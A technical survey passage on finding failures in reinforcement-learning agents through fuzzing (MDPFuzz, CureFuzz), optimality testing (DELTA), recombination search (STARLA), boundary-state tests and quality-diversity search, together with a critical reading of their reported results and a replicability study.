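In the first phase, DELTA searches for safety failures using CureFuzz, an existing fuzzing tool, and saves every state, action, reward and next state. It then trains a second agent, called the challenger, by offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed set of records without interacting with the environment again. The challenger can outperform the agent that produced the records, for example by combining the good opening of one episode with the good ending of another. It only needs to do better from some starting states.

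In the second phase, DELTA generates new starting states and runs both agents from each one. It reports an "optimality issue" whenever

R(challenger) > R(agent) + δ,

where R is the total reward of the episode and δ is a margin set by the tester. He and colleagues set δ to zero in all their experiments, so any advantage counted, however small.

DELTA was tested on Cart Pole, Mountain Car, Acrobot and two simulated walking robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2D. Each phase ran for two hours and was repeated five times. With BCQ, the most productive of three offline training algorithms, DELTA reported an average of 2,518 issues per environment, with individual averages from 106 in Cart Pole to 5,450 in Acrobot.

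DELTA needs a simulator, though not the agent's weights. It trains the challenger offline, without new episodes, but to decide whether a run is a failure it must run both the tested agent and the challenger from the same starting state. Each test therefore takes two episodes instead of one. On a physical robot, someone would have to set up the same starting position twice.

The method also assumes that the agent always takes the same action in the same state and that the environment always responds in the same way. Otherwise the challenger might win through luck. For random environments, He and colleagues run each agent five times from each start and report an issue if a one-sided Mann–Whitney test finds the challenger's rewards higher at the 5% level. They found 88 issues on a version of Hopper with random wind, compared with 1,739 on the ordinary version. Part of the drop is because each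 start now takes ten episodes, so fewer starts can be tested. The 5% level also allows up to about 50 false reports for every 1,000 starts on which the agents are equally good, so the 88 reports are hard to interpret without knowing how many starts DELTA tried.

### Whether a small reward gap is a bug

The argument for reporting every gap is that waste matters even when nothing crashes. He et al. mention a robot arm that uses more energy than necessary, and a delivery robot whose congested routes make accidents and flat batteries more likely. In a deterministic environment, a win by the challenger also proves that a higher reward was possible from that start. Eisenhut et al. count any suboptimal plan as a bug.

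But with δ at zero, the label "issue" covers very different events. In Cart Pole, the agent earns at most 500 points, by keeping the pole up for 500 steps. If the challenger earns more than the agent, the agent must have let the pole fall or the cart run too far, so all the Cart Pole issues are ordinary safety failures. In Mountain Car, where the agent loses one point per step, reaching the hilltop in 128 steps is an issue if the challenger needs 127, though few people would call that a bug.

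The number of such gaps is a poor measure of how good the agent is. The Acrobot challengers averaged −84.2, slightly worse than the agent's −81.3, yet Acrobot produced the most issues. Two agents of similar quality will each win from some starts, and DELTA counts only the challenger's wins. The count also depends on the choice of challenger. In Mountain Car, the BCQ challengers exposed 3,752 issues, while challengers trained with another algorithm, CQL, exposed 2,144 in the same agent, even though the CQL challengers had the higher average reward. He et al. also grouped the agent's behaviour on the reported Mountain Car starts and found only three or four patterns.

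He and colleagues' best evidence that the gaps are useful comes from a repair experiment, in which they trained each agent further on the episodes where the challenger had beaten it. Walker2D's average reward rose from 3,926 to 4,399, and its failures on the known safety tests fell from 252 to about 6. The repair was less complete on new tests, where a fresh two-hour search still found 105 failures, though this was well under half the original number. The experiment compared the repaired agents only with the originals, so some of the improvement may have come from the additional training rather than from the choice of episodes.

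A higher reward also does not always mean better behaviour. Hopper earns reward for moving forward quickly, so a challenger could win by hopping faster while coming closer to a fall. DELTA treats the reward function as a correct statement of the goal, so any flaw in that function becomes a flaw in the oracle.

It makes more sense to reserve "failure" for runs that break a requirement, and to report the remaining gaps with their sizes. A tester can choose δ before the search starts, based on a loss that would matter to the user, such as a delay of ten seconds or a tenth of the battery. Eisenhut and colleagues suggest that a search could look for the largest gaps instead of as many gaps as possible, which would put the most wasteful decisions at the top of the developer's list.

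## Fuzzing: mutating the starting situation

Random testing draws each configuration independently of earlier runs, whereas fuzzing takes an earlier test, changes it slightly and runs the agent again. If the parking agent narrowly missed a parked car from one starting position, it may well hit that car from a position half a metre away.

Fuzzing comes from software testing. A fuzzer for an image viewer might start with a few valid image files, flip some bits in one of them and open the result. If the altered file makes the program execute code that no earlier file had reached, the fuzzer keeps it, because further changes to that file may reach more new code. Neural networks have no equally convenient measure of new behavior. Testers of image classifiers have recorded which neurons each input activates, but this requires access to the network and treats every input separately, whereas an agent's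 run is a long series of related inputs. Fuzzers for agents therefore rely mainly on the reward and on how unusual the run was.

### The fuzzing loop

Most fuzzers for agents follow the same steps:

1. Draw a number of configurations at random, run the agent on each, and store them in a pool of seed tests.
2. Pick a seed test from the pool, giving some a better chance than others.
3. Change it slightly. If the result breaks the rules for a valid configuration, discard it and pick again.
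4. Run the agent from the altered configuration.
5. Apply the oracle. If the run failed, add the configuration to the list of failures.
6. If the run passed but looks promising, add the configuration to the pool, where it becomes a seed test itself.
7. Repeat from step 2 until the simulator budget runs out.

Fuzzers differ mainly in how they choose a seed test in step 2 and what they count as promising in step 6. Each mutation is small, but mutations accumulate because one promising test can produce another. After many rounds, the pool may contain configurations far from any the tester first drew.

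*MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) applied this loop to trained agents, and several later tools build on it. MDPFuzz alters only the starting situation, because later changes could produce impossible sequences. For example, moving a nearby car between two frames in the middle of a drive would show the agent a sequence of images that could never occur on a road.

Pang and colleagues also explain why their oracle checks for collisions rather than odd decisions. They ran a driving agent 1,000 times in the simulator CARLA and forced it to steer fully left or fully right in some of the 100 frames of each run. The agent never crashed when they overrode 1% of its decisions, and it crashed in only 11.5% of runs when they overrode half. A single strange action is therefore weak evidence of a fault, because the agent usually recovers.

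### How MDPFuzz chooses a test and decides whether to keep it

MDPFuzz picks seed tests according to their sensitivity. It runs the agent from a starting state s, runs it again from a slightly shifted state s + Δ, and computes

E(s) = |r(s) − r(s + Δ)| / ‖Δ‖,

where r is the total reward of the episode and ‖Δ‖ is the size of the shift. A high value means that a small change in the start makes a large difference to the result. The chance of picking a seed test is its sensitivity divided by the sum of all the sensitivities in the pool.

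Suppose the pool contains three parking tests, and MDPFuzz measures the sensitivity of each by moving the car 0.5 metres.

| Seed test | Reward | Reward after the shift | Sensitivity | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12 | −13 | 2 | 10% |
| B | −15 | −21 | 12 | 60% |
| C | −30 | −27 | 6 | 30% |

Test C has by far the lowest reward, but MDPFuzz picks it only half as often as B because it doesn't use the reward itself to choose. The shift helped the agent in test C, but the formula takes the absolute difference, so an improvement raises the sensitivity as much as an equal decline.

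Suppose MDPFuzz picks B and moves the car 0.3 metres, and the agent then parks safely with a reward of −18. This reward is lower than B's −15, so MDPFuzz adds the altered test to the pool. It then runs another episode to measure the new test's sensitivity. If the sensitivity is 10, the sum of the sensitivities rises from 20 to 30, and the chances of being picked next become 7% for A, 40% for B, 20% for C and 33% for the new test.

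If the reward had been −14, higher than B's, MDPFuzz would have kept the altered test only if the run differed enough from earlier ones. Either a low reward or novelty is enough for MDPFuzz to keep a test.

Lin and colleagues point out that the reward gives less guidance when the agent is very good. In Cart Pole, all successful tests earn the same reward, so an altered test that passes never scores below a seed test that also passed. Sensitivity is also zero unless the small shift turns a pass into a failure or changes the length of a failed run. The fuzzer can still concentrate on seed tests close to a known failure, but reward and sensitivity don't help it find other failures, so novelty should matter most in tasks like this.

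### Measuring whether a run is new

MDPFuzz measures the novelty of a new run by summarising all the earlier runs in a probability density and computing the density around the new one. On a driving task with 100 states per run, Pang and colleagues found that this took 0.25 seconds regardless of the number of earlier runs. Comparing the new run with every earlier one took 54 seconds with 1,000 stored runs and 157 seconds with 3,000.

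The density comes from a Gaussian mixture model, which describes how points are spread by adding together several bell-shaped curves:

p(s) = φ₁N(s; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + φ_K N(s; μ_K, Σ_K).

Each curve N has a centre μ, a spread Σ and a weight φ, and the weights sum to 1. The density is high around states the agent has often visited and low elsewhere.

A run is a sequence of states, so MDPFuzz needs the density of the whole sequence. Under the Markov assumption, the density of a run s₀, s₁, …, s_M is

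p(s₀) × [p(s₀, s₁) / p(s₀)] × [p(s₁, s₂) / p(s₁)] × … × [p(s_(M−1), s_M) / p(s_(M−1))].

Each ratio is the density of the next state given the current one. MDPFuzz therefore needs only two mixture models, one for single states and one for pairs of consecutive states, however long the run is.

If a run of three states has p(s₀) = 0.2, p(s₀, s₁) = 0.06, p(s₁) = 0.1 and p(s₁, s₂) = 0.012, its density is 0.2 × (0.06 / 0.2) × (0.012 / 0.1) = 0.0072. This is below a threshold of 0.01, so MDPFuzz treats the run as new, keeps the test and adjusts both mixture models to include the run. Similar runs then get a higher density. In an example from Pang and colleagues, a run's density rose from 0.008 to 0.048 after the adjustment, so the fuzzer would keep later runs like it only if they lowered the reward.

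### What MDPFuzz found

Pang and colleagues tested five systems for 12 hours each, after two hours of random sampling to fill the pool. Two were driving agents in CARLA, one trained by reinforcement learning and the other by imitating an expert. In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot must cross rough ground without falling. In Coop Navi, three agents must reach a set of landmarks without colliding. ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for aircraft, tested here in a version that uses neural networks trained on labelled examples. The table gives averages over three runs.

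| System under test | Altered tests | Failures | Failures per 1,000 altered tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 3,477 | 162 | 46.5 |
| CARLA, imitation learning | 3,167 | 88 | 27.8 |
| BipedalWalker | 6,602 | 124 | 18.8 |
| ACAS Xu | 161,543 | 136 | 0.84 |
| Coop Navi | 531,200 | 81 | 0.15 |

These counts are hard to interpret because the paper has no random-testing baseline to compare them with. It does report that the random sampling produced almost no failures, with only one in two hours for the first CARLA agent. If those tests ran at the same speed as the later ones, there were about 580 of them, so failures were roughly 27 times as common among the altered tests. This ratio is very uncertain because the random sampling found only one failure, but fuzzing probably helped a great deal on that agent.

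The benefit is less clear for BipedalWalker. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) found that an agent trained on this task with the same algorithm failed 1.6% of random tests. If the agent that Pang and colleagues tested was about as reliable, its 1.9% failure rate on altered tests was hardly an improvement over random testing.

Failures can also help repair an agent. Pang and colleagues hand-labelled the failing ACAS Xu frames with the correct action, then trained the networks further on these frames and on ordinary runs. A new 12-hour search found 29 failures, down from 139, while the average reward on 3,000 ordinary starts barely changed.

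Pang and colleagues also compared MDPFuzz with a simpler version that has no mixture models and keeps a test only if it lowers the reward. The full version found more failures on every system. On ACAS Xu, the simpler version found hardly anything new after four hours and then ran out of seed tests, while the full version found 37 more failures in the remaining eight hours. They took this as strong evidence that the novelty measure works.

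### The replicability study

In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) came to the opposite conclusion. They first ran the original code on four tasks (ACAS Xu, BipedalWalker, Coop Navi and CARLA) and found several bugs. In Coop Navi, the program stored a reference to each starting state instead of a copy. The state changed as the episode ran, so the pool filled with final states, which the fuzzer then mutated. In BipedalWalker, about one mutation in five left the test unchanged.

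The simpler version, which Mazouni and Gotlieb call Fuzzer, was missing from the code for every task except BipedalWalker. The BipedalWalker version still computed the densities and then ignored them, which wasted much of its time. When Mazouni and Gotlieb asked for the missing versions, the original authors suggested switching off the novelty condition in one line of MDPFuzz. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect that the published comparison used this method, which would have put Fuzzer at a disadvantage because the budget was set in hours, not tests.

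With the bugs corrected and the unnecessary computation removed, Fuzzer found more failures than MDPFuzz on three of the four tasks. On those three, it ran as many tests in less than six hours as MDPFuzz ran in twelve. MDPFuzz was better only on CARLA, where the simulation takes up most of the time. When Mazouni and Gotlieb left the main Coop Navi bug in place, MDPFuzz beat Fuzzer on that task too, as in the original paper. This suggests that the bug was already present when Pang and colleagues ran their experiments.

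Mazouni and Gotlieb then rewrote both fuzzers from the published algorithm and compared them with random testing on seven tasks. The added tasks were Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and a grid world in which a taxi collects passengers. Each method could now run 5,000 tests, including 1,000 random ones to fill the fuzzers' pools, so slow computation no longer counted against MDPFuzz. They repeated each experiment five times, or three times for CARLA.

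Fuzzer still found at least as many failures as MDPFuzz on every task. It found 175% more on ACAS Xu and 33% more on CARLA, and the two found similar numbers on the other tasks. The mixture models also more than doubled the total running time on every task except CARLA. Mazouni and Gotlieb tried changing the models' settings, using three novelty thresholds and 20 combinations of the other two parameters, but no combination did clearly better than the others.

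This may be because, as they observed, most of the densities were either close to zero or enormous. Multiplying so many ratios naturally produces such extremes. A run of 100 states has 99 ratios. Their product is about 0.00003 if they average 0.9, and about 12,500 if they average 1.1. Two fairly similar runs can therefore end up on opposite sides of any threshold. The original code partly avoided this by capping each ratio at 1, but the published algorithm has no cap, and the capped version is no longer a density.

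The study supports the rest of the fuzzing loop, since both fuzzers found more failures than random testing on six of the seven tasks. The exception was Lunar Lander, where the agent failed on only about 0.5% of starts and all three methods did equally well. Mazouni and Gotlieb mapped the failures on that task with four million evenly spaced tests and found the failures concentrated in certain regions, including one corner. Once a test reaches such a region, small changes to it should find more failures, so the lack of any advantage is surprising. Mazouni and Gotlieb do not explain it.

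Two-dimensional maps of the failures gave little sign that the novelty measure led to more varied failures, which might still have made it worthwhile. On CARLA and Coop Navi, random testing found the most widely scattered failures, while those found by both fuzzers were concentrated in particular clusters. These results count against one way of measuring novelty, and three later methods measure or use it differently.

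### CureFuzz: novelty as a prediction error

CureFuzz, which DELTA uses to find its initial safety failures, replaces the mixture models with two small neural networks. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea from a technique that encourages agents to explore during training.

The target network T has random weights that never change, so its outputs have no meaning. The predictor network P has the same structure and learns to imitate T on the states that the agent visits. The novelty of a state s is the imitation error:

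‖T(s) − P(s)‖².

This works because P learns to match T's output only on the kinds of state it has been trained on. Suppose T turns a state into the pair (0.7, −0.2) and P, which has not been trained on anything similar, gives (0.1, 0.0). The error is 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40. After several runs through similar states, P might give (0.65, −0.18), and the error drops to about 0.003. P does not have to predict anything about the environment, and the computation does not slow down as the number of past runs grows. CureFuzz took about 0.01 seconds per test to choose a seed test and evaluate the result, compared with up to a second for MDPFuzz.

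The novelty of a run is the average error over its states. Averaging avoids the exploding products of the mixture models, but it can hide a brief unusual moment. In a run of 300 states, ten very unusual ones carry only a thirtieth of the weight in the average.

CureFuzz uses novelty when it picks a seed test as well as when it decides whether to keep one. The chance of picking a test is proportional to its energy,

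E = e^(−αr) + e^(βi) + γd,

where r is the total reward, i is the novelty of the run, and d is how far the final state moves when the start changes slightly. The tester sets the scaling factors α, β and γ. Here a low reward directly raises a test's chance of selection, which it does not do in MDPFuzz. The exponential makes the choice of α important. With α = 1, a run with a reward of −10 contributes about 22,000 to its energy and would drown out the other two terms. CureFuzz keeps an altered test if its novelty exceeds a threshold or its reward is lower than that of the original.

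He and colleagues tested the same five systems as Pang and colleagues, for 12 hours each, with five repetitions. They report that CureFuzz found between 46% and 422% more failures than MDPFuzz, with the smallest gain on ACAS Xu and the largest on BipedalWalker. CureFuzz also found a greater variety of failures. To measure variety, they divided each dimension of the state space into 100 intervals and counted the resulting cells that contained a failure. On the CARLA agent trained by reinforcement learning, CureFuzz found failures in about 89 cells, compared with about 30 for MDPFuzz.

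However, they used the MDPFuzz code that Pang and colleagues had released, in which Mazouni and Gotlieb found the bugs. Those bugs may therefore explain part of the gap, especially on Coop Navi. They are less likely to explain the BipedalWalker result, because fixing the mutation bug there made no difference to MDPFuzz in the replicability study.

A comparison within CureFuzz avoids this problem. When He and colleagues removed the curiosity signal, which measures novelty, the number of failures found fell from 295 to 46 on the first CARLA agent and from 658 to 367 on BipedalWalker. It fell by at least 44% on all five systems. MDPFuzz, by contrast, did as well or better without its novelty measure. CureFuzz may benefit more because its measure is better, or because it also uses the measure to pick seed tests. No experiment in either paper distinguishes between these explanations.

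### Stopping runs early

Fuzzers can also use novelty to save simulator time. SeqDivFuzz, by Wang and colleagues, estimates during each run whether the sequence of states will add any variety. According to Kang and colleagues, it stops runs that are not diverse and moves on to the next test.

A closely related tool, IIFuzzing, is instead trained to recognise patterns of interaction that are unlikely to end in a failure, and it stops runs that show them. In *Fuzz Testing for Sequential Decision-making Model with Intervening Inert Sequences*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that on four common test set-ups it found between 16.7% and 54.5% more failures than the latest earlier fuzzer in the same time, and that the failures were more varied.

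Stopping runs early lets a fuzzer run more tests, but it misses any failures that would have occurred later in the stopped runs. Suppose a full run takes 300 steps and the fuzzer stops 60% of runs after 100. The average length falls to 180 steps, so the fuzzer can run 1.67 times as many tests in the same total number of steps. If it stops runs that would have failed as often as other runs, it misses 60% of the failures and finds only two thirds as many as it would without stopping early. It finds more failures only if it stops fewer than 40% of the runs that would have failed.

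Stopping a run early because it resembles a previous one is risky. Two parking runs may be almost identical until the last few metres, where one ends safely and the other in a collision. A stopped run also has no known outcome, so the tester cannot count it as a pass when estimating the agent's reliability. Even so, when Kang and colleagues compared SeqDivFuzz with other methods, it stood out for the variety of failures it found. Early stopping is most useful when simulation is slow, and saves little time on a fast task such as Cart Pole.

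### Generating tests with a diffusion model

The methods so far all start from an existing test. Li and colleagues, in *Generative Model Based Testing on Decision Making Policies*, instead train a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to propose complete tests. They add random noise to a set of starting configurations in small steps until nothing recognisable remains, and teach the network to reverse the steps. The trained network can then start from pure noise and produce a new configuration that resembles the originals.

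The method favours tests whose final states are new. He et al. explain that it retrains the generator in every iteration, which takes far longer than updating CureFuzz's predictor. They also criticise it for ignoring everything before the final state. It would treat two parking runs that both end in bay 20 as the same, even if the car narrowly missed a parked car in only one of them.

A generator may have two advantages over small alterations. It can reach a distant part of the configuration space in one step, whereas a fuzzer must get there through a series of tests, each worth keeping. It can also learn which settings belong together. Li and colleagues claim that their generator adapts easily to different search spaces and ensures that the tests are valid. The claim about validity is strong for a learned model, because a generator trained on many valid car parks will usually avoid putting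 a parked car in the target bay, but only an explicit check can guarantee that it does.

He and colleagues ran the method on their five systems, and it found more failures than MDPFuzz on four of them. On Coop Navi, it also found more failures than CureFuzz, 185 compared with 85. Most of these failures had the agents near the edge of the permitted area, and the method covered less of the state space overall. A tester who wanted to know whether the agents collide in the middle of the area would learn less from these failures than from CureFuzz's smaller set. Kang and colleagues found that generative methods needed far more iterations than fuzzers to find each distinct failure.

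### What these methods need

Pang et al. and He et al. both call their tools black-box, which is accurate with respect to the agent. None of the five methods in the table needs the network's weights, gradients or training log. They only have to run the agent, but they need much more from the simulator.

| Method | What it needs from the simulator |
|---|---|
| Fuzzer without novelty guidance | Set any valid configuration and change it slightly; total reward; a verdict |
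| MDPFuzz | The same, plus the state at every step |
| CureFuzz | The same as MDPFuzz |
| SeqDivFuzz | Set any valid configuration; states during the run; a way to abandon an episode |
| Diffusion-based generation | Set any valid configuration; the final state; valid examples to train on |

Setting the configuration freely is the most demanding requirement, because someone has to define which configurations are valid and how to alter them. Pang and colleagues did this separately for every task. In CARLA they shifted the positions and angles of all 100 vehicles and let the simulator reject impossible arrangements. In BipedalWalker they changed the sequence of ground types, but kept the first 20 sections flat and put a flat section between any two obstacles, so a good agent could always get across. For ACAS Xu they capped aircraft speed at 1,100 feet per second. If these rules are too loose,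 the fuzzer collects unsolvable tests, and if they are too strict, it misses some situations in which the agent would fail.

The size of the alterations also matters. A very small change mostly repeats the original run, while a very large one discards the information gained from that run and amounts to random testing. He et al. call this size critical to performance, but they reused the settings from MDPFuzz and did not compare alternatives.

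Measuring sensitivity requires a simulator that repeats runs exactly. Mazouni and Gotlieb note that vehicles in CARLA choose their direction at random when they enter a junction, and that a tester cannot fully control this. Suppose chance alone makes the reward differ by 2 points between two runs. If the fuzzer shifted the start by 0.1 between those runs, it calculates a sensitivity of 20, even if the shift had no effect. It will then keep returning to that seed test because of a random difference. Averaging several runs would reduce the error, but each repetition uses part of the simulator budget.

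Both problems are worse on a physical robot. If a person can place the robot only to within two centimetres, a deliberate shift of one centimetre can't be distinguished from placement error, and the measured sensitivity mostly reflects how carefully the person placed the robot. At one minute per test, including setup, the 5,000 tests that Mazouni and Gotlieb gave each method would also take about 83 hours of continuous work.

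## Guided search for failing episodes

Fuzzers build new tests from earlier ones that earned a low reward or produced an unusual run. Other methods guide the search with different information, such as the agent's own estimates, a known solution to the task, a description of the agent's behaviour, or human knowledge of what makes the task hard. One reason to use such information is that reward is often a poor predictor of where a good agent will fail.

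### When reward is a poor guide

Reward helps a search only if it falls as tests get closer to a failure. Lin and colleagues mapped the reward across the starting configurations of four agents, each of which failed fewer than 3 in every 1,000 random tests. The maps looked very different:

- In Cart Pole, where every passing test earns the same reward, the map was flat right up to the failures.
- In Lunar Lander, the failures lay towards one corner, but passing tests in the centre also earned low rewards. A search for low rewards could get stuck there.
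- In Mountain Car, passing tests with low rewards surrounded the failures, so a search for low rewards would be led to them.
- In Humanoid, some failures lay near tests with medium rewards, but tests with high rewards surrounded them too.

Lin and colleagues argue that reward stops being a useful guide when an agent is nearly flawless, because rewards are then high almost everywhere. The maps suggest that the design of the reward matters at least as much as the agent's reliability. The Mountain Car agent was the most reliable of the four, yet its reward was the most helpful. The agent loses a point for every step, so a difficult start lowers the reward even when the agent passes.

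Reward can also favour the wrong behaviour. Zolfagharian and colleagues give the example of a car that ignores stop signs, arrives early and receives a higher reward as a result. A search for low rewards would tend to miss such runs.

### Recombining episodes with STARLA

STARLA, the data-box method by Zolfagharian and colleagues, combines reward with two other signals. It searches among whole episodes, each recorded as a list of states and actions, and creates new ones with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best members of a population. To save simulator time, STARLA evaluates most of the new episodes without running them.

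It does this with a random forest, a classifier that combines the predictions of many decision trees. The forest takes as input which groups of similar states occur in an episode, regardless of order, and learns which combinations tend to end in failure. The groups are those described earlier, based on the agent's action values and a constant d that sets how coarse the groups are.

The choice of d has a large effect on the forest's accuracy. In Cart Pole, d = 0.005 produced about 195,000 groups, and the forest classified 63% of episodes correctly. Always predicting a pass would have been right for about 65% of the data. With d = 1, there were 1,035 groups and accuracy was 97%, but with d = 100, only four groups remained and accuracy fell to 77%.

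The search works as follows:

1. Run the agent from random starts to fill the population, with 1,500 episodes in the case of Cart Pole.
2. Score each episode on its total reward, its predicted probability of failure and the agent's average certainty about its actions. Low reward, a high probability of failure and low certainty all count in an episode's favour.
3. Choose a high-scoring episode and cut it at a random step. Find another episode that contains a state from the same group, and swap the parts after the cut.
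4. Occasionally alter one state in an episode, for example by moving the cart slightly, and run the agent from there.
5. Keep the best episodes and repeat, for up to ten generations.
6. Run the final episodes in the simulator and discard those that cannot be reproduced.

Suppose one Cart Pole episode drifts to the right for 80 steps and then recovers, while another reaches a similar state at step 50 and then leaves the track. Step 3 of the search can join the first 80 steps of the first episode to the part of the second that follows step 50, which gives a new episode that drifts and then fails.

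### Whether a recombined episode can really occur

The two states at the join are in the same group because the agent expects similar rewards from them, but they may differ physically, so the new episode can contain a jump that the simulator would never produce. Zolfagharian and colleagues acknowledge that step 3 does not guarantee a valid episode, which is why they need step 6.

In that step they put the simulator into the episode's first state and let the agent act. If the agent chooses a different action from the recorded one, they replace its observation with the recorded state and let it choose again. If it now chooses the recorded action, the run continues. Otherwise they discard the episode. They justify the replacements by arguing that real sensors are noisy and that the recorded and actual states were very similar. The cosine distance between the two states was below 0.25 in 94%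 of these cases in Cart Pole and 99% in Mountain Car.

These figures are weak evidence because cosine distance compares the direction of two lists of numbers and ignores their magnitude. If every number in one Cart Pole state is ten times as large as in another, the distance between them is zero. A Mountain Car state consists of a position and a much smaller velocity, so the velocity hardly affects the distance. For example, the cosine distance between a car at −0.4 moving right at 0.05 per step and a car at −1.1 moving left at the same speed is only about 0.014, calculated from the raw numbers. The second car is about to cross the left border, which counts as a failure in this version of the task.

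An episode that needed replacements therefore shows how the agent acts when it receives false observations at particular moments. The simulator still computes the consequences of its actions, so the failure is physically possible, but the agent might never fail this way with correct observations. Zolfagharian and colleagues had set out to avoid tests that disturb the agent's observations, because such tests measure robustness instead of ordinary behaviour. They describe the deviations as infrequent. A tester could check which failures depend on false observations by rerunning each episode from the same start without replacements.

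### What STARLA found

When Zolfagharian and colleagues ran the same number of episodes with each method, STARLA found 2,861 failures in Cart Pole, compared with 2,291 for random testing, and 657 in Mountain Car, compared with 591. If STARLA's initial random episodes are not counted, for example because the agent's supplier has already run them, its advantage rises from 25% to 32% in Cart Pole and from 11% to 19% in Mountain Car.

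These gains are modest for a classifier with 97% or 99% accuracy. The search produced an average of 5,313 candidate episodes in Cart Pole and 2,809 in Mountain Car, but at most 45% and 17% of them, respectively, were failures. One likely reason is that the forest's accuracy was measured on genuine episodes, while the search applies it to recombined ones. Selecting for a high predicted probability of failure also favours episodes that the forest wrongly predicts will fail. STARLA also keeps some candidates only for their low reward or low certainty.

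The agents also failed often in random tests, about 33% of the time in Cart Pole and 13% in Mountain Car. The Cart Pole rate was high partly because the reward had no penalty for leaving the track. With an agent as reliable as the one that Lin and colleagues tested on Cart Pole, 1,500 random episodes would contain three or four failures, far too few to train the forest. STARLA would then have to rely on failures from the training log. *DreamTest* (2026) warns that such records can be out of date by the time training ends, and recommends rerunning the configurations with the final agent.

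STARLA took an average of 89 minutes on Cart Pole. Random testing could run far more than 6,941 episodes in that time, and Zolfagharian and colleagues accept that random testing may do better when simulation is fast. STARLA makes more sense for slow simulators, but neither of the two tasks it was tested on used one.

The failures can also help explain what goes wrong. Zolfagharian and colleagues trained decision trees to separate failing episodes from passing ones and extracted rules from the branches. One rule for failing Cart Pole episodes requires a state in which the cart is near the right edge and the pole leans strongly to the right. The agent has to push right to save the pole, which takes the cart off the track. The rule also requires the absence of a state in which the cart is further from the edge and the pole more upright, from which the agent could still have recovered. A developer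 who reads this rule would look at the agent's decisions several steps before the failure.

STARLA needs data-box access to the agent, which must have a limited set of possible actions. The tester must also be able to choose the starting state, continue an episode from an altered state and replace the agent's observations.

### Starting the agent in dangerous situations

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* finds dangerous situations before running the agent. It solves the task with a depth-first search, which tries one action after another until it reaches the goal or an unsafe state. After an unsafe state, the search backtracks to the last state with an untried action and continues from there. The route that finally reaches the goal is called the reference trace. The boundary states are the states on this trace where the search also tried an action that led to an unsafe state.

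In a small example, the search moves from state 0 to state 1 and takes action *a*, which leads into states 2 to 5, all dead ends. It returns to state 1 and takes action *b*, which leads to state 6 and then state 7. In state 7, action *a* leads to another dead end, while action *b* reaches the goal, state 10. The reference trace is therefore 0, 1, 6, 7, 10, and the boundary states are 1 and 7.

Formally, in a boundary state, the agent can still avoid failure, but at least one action may lead to a state from which every policy fails. The search only approximates this definition. It also backtracks when it revisits a state, so it can treat a harmless loop as a dead end.

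If an action can have several outcomes, the search repeats it. To see an outcome of probability p at least once with confidence c, it needs

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

repetitions. For p = 0.1 and c = 0.9, n is 22. This confidence applies to one outcome of one action. If ten actions each have a different outcome with probability 0.1, the chance of seeing all ten is only about 35%.

Each test then repeats the actions of the reference trace up to a chosen point and hands control to the agent. The agent fails if it reaches an unsafe state within a set number of steps. There are three sets of tests:

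- The simple set hands over at each boundary state.
- The interval set also hands over a few steps earlier and later.
- The action-coverage set goes back k steps from each boundary state and tries every combination of k actions before handing over. With five possible actions and k = 2, this makes 25 tests per boundary state.

In the first two sets, the agent always starts on the reference trace, and the rest of the trace shows a way to reach the goal. These tests are therefore solvable if the environment is repeatable, and the tester does not need other agents to confirm it. Tests in the action-coverage set may be unsolvable, because the forced actions may already have made failure unavoidable.

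The case study was Super Mario Bros., a video game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies and pits. The search took a few minutes on a laptop. After 80,000 training episodes, the agent with the largest choice of actions failed about 38% of its runs in the simple set, while an agent that could only run and jump to the right failed 10%. The interval set revealed failures around two boundary states that were not found with the simple set. Agents with higher average rewards generally failed less often (a correlation of −0.7), but among lightly trained agents, the safest one earned the lowest reward.

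The 38% figure measures how well the agent recovers from dangerous situations, not how often it fails in ordinary play. Recovering matters for a car that another driver can force into a dangerous position, but much less for an agent whose own choices keep it well away from danger.

The boundary states also come from only one route through the task. Zolfagharian and colleagues object that a suitable reference trace may be hard to find and may not lead to every dangerous situation. An agent that takes a different route could meet dangers that the search missed. But the tests don't depend on a particular agent, so a developer can reuse them after every round of training.

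Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, used the same tests to repair agents. When an agent failed near a boundary state, they trained it further on examples of safe behaviour from the same part of the task. This fixed most of the detected failures in Super Mario Bros. and in grid-world navigation tasks. Extra training without the repair did not make the agents safer. He and colleagues' repair experiment with DELTA did not include this comparison.

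The method does not need access to the agent's internals, but the search has to return to earlier states many times. With five actions, each repeated 22 times, exploring one state takes 110 simulated steps, plus the steps needed to replay the route if the simulator cannot save its state. Running the tests is easier, because replaying a list of actions is enough to place the agent in mid-episode. Replay works in a game where the same buttons produce nearly the same result. On a physical robot, the same motor commands would soon lead to a different position, and the search would have to crash the robot repeatedly to find the boundary states.

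### Keeping different kinds of failure

A search that always prefers the lowest reward may return a hundred versions of the same crash. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, address this with quality-diversity search, a type of evolutionary algorithm that looks for many good solutions that differ from one another. Their main version uses an existing algorithm called MAP-Elites:

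1. Choose two numbers that describe how the agent behaved in a run. For Lunar Lander, they are the craft's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touches the ground.
2. Divide the possible values into a grid of 50 by 50 cells.
3. Run random tests, put each into the cell that matches the agent's behaviour, and keep only the test with the lowest reward in each cell.
4. Alter one of the kept tests slightly, run it and find its cell.
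5. Store the new test if the cell is empty or if its reward is lower than that of the test already there. Then return to step 4.

The main difference from the fuzzing loop is that each test competes only with tests in which the agent behaved similarly. For example, a hard landing to the left of the pad that earns −110 replaces a hard landing in the same cell that earned −40, but it cannot replace a gentle landing on the right that earned 200. The gentle landing stays in the grid, and altering it may lead to a different kind of failure.

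Mazouni and colleagues use reward because a pass or fail verdict does not show how close a run came to failing. The method therefore shares some of the weaknesses of reward. If a slow but safe landing receives less reward than a quick crash in the same cell, the safe landing replaces the crash. A tester should record every failure separately so that none is lost.

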